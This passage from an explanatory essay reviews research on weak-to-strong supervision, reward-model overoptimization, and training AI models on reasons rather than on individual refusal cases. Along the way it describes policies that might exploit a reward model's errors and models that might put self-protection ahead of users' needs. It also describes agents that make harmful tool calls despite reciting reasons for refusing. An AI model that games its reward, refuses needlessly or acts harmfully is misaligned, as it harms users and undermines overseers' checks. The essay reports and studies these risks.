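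Recent research has focused on when the effect occurs. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of the strong model's pre-training, and cites other recent work on whether the effect persists when the situation changes or the labels contain misleading patterns. Both problems would be common in safety work, where the weak supervisor labels easy cases and the candidate will face harder ones.

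*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to use weak labels only where the strong model needs them. It trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. One version, trained only on science questions from a single collection, generalized to some degree when tested on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. A developer would need much better generalization before letting the classifier decide when to ignore a supervisor's warning, because confident errors would then pass without any outside check.

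Gao and colleagues found a related and fairly encouraging result. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, which had only 12 million. The larger policy gained less from the training, but it didn't exploit the reward model's errors more, and the true score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. All their models were far less capable than today's, and a policy that can infer how the reward model scores answers might behave differently.

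### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Each refusal in a training set is a single case, and the tool experiments show how narrowly a model can learn from such cases. Two leading developers now hope that explanations will generalize better. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, mainly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes matters. It gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs in other situations too.

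In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. It reasoned that instructions can't cover every situation, so more capable models need judgment for the rest. The company is exploring ways to train models on why its principles matter.

In inverse constraint learning terms, a reason would help a model identify the constraint behind the demonstrations. Refusing to reveal a patient's record in chat is consistent with both a rule about what the model says and a rule about privacy. An explanation that mentions privacy favors the privacy rule, which also covers a tool call that retrieves the record.

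The measured evidence is indirect. *AgentBoundary* tested a plug-in called a Thought aligner with ten combinations of models and agent software. With the plug-in, agents completed more authorized work in all ten combinations and blocked hidden harm at least as well as before in eight. The researchers conclude that agents must reason about what their actions will do, since a request's appearance can mislead them. That fits the developers' hope, but the experiment didn't compare training on reasons with training on cases. More reasoning also isn't enough by itself, because the reasoning models that Kini and colleagues tested often behaved worse than their baselines.

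To test this directly, a developer would train two copies of a model on the same refusals in conversation, but include explanations for the refusals in only one copy's training. The developer would then give both copies tools and the same plain requests, some harmful and some harmless. The developer would have to score the tool calls themselves, since a model that has learned to recite the reasons for refusing could still make a harmful call.
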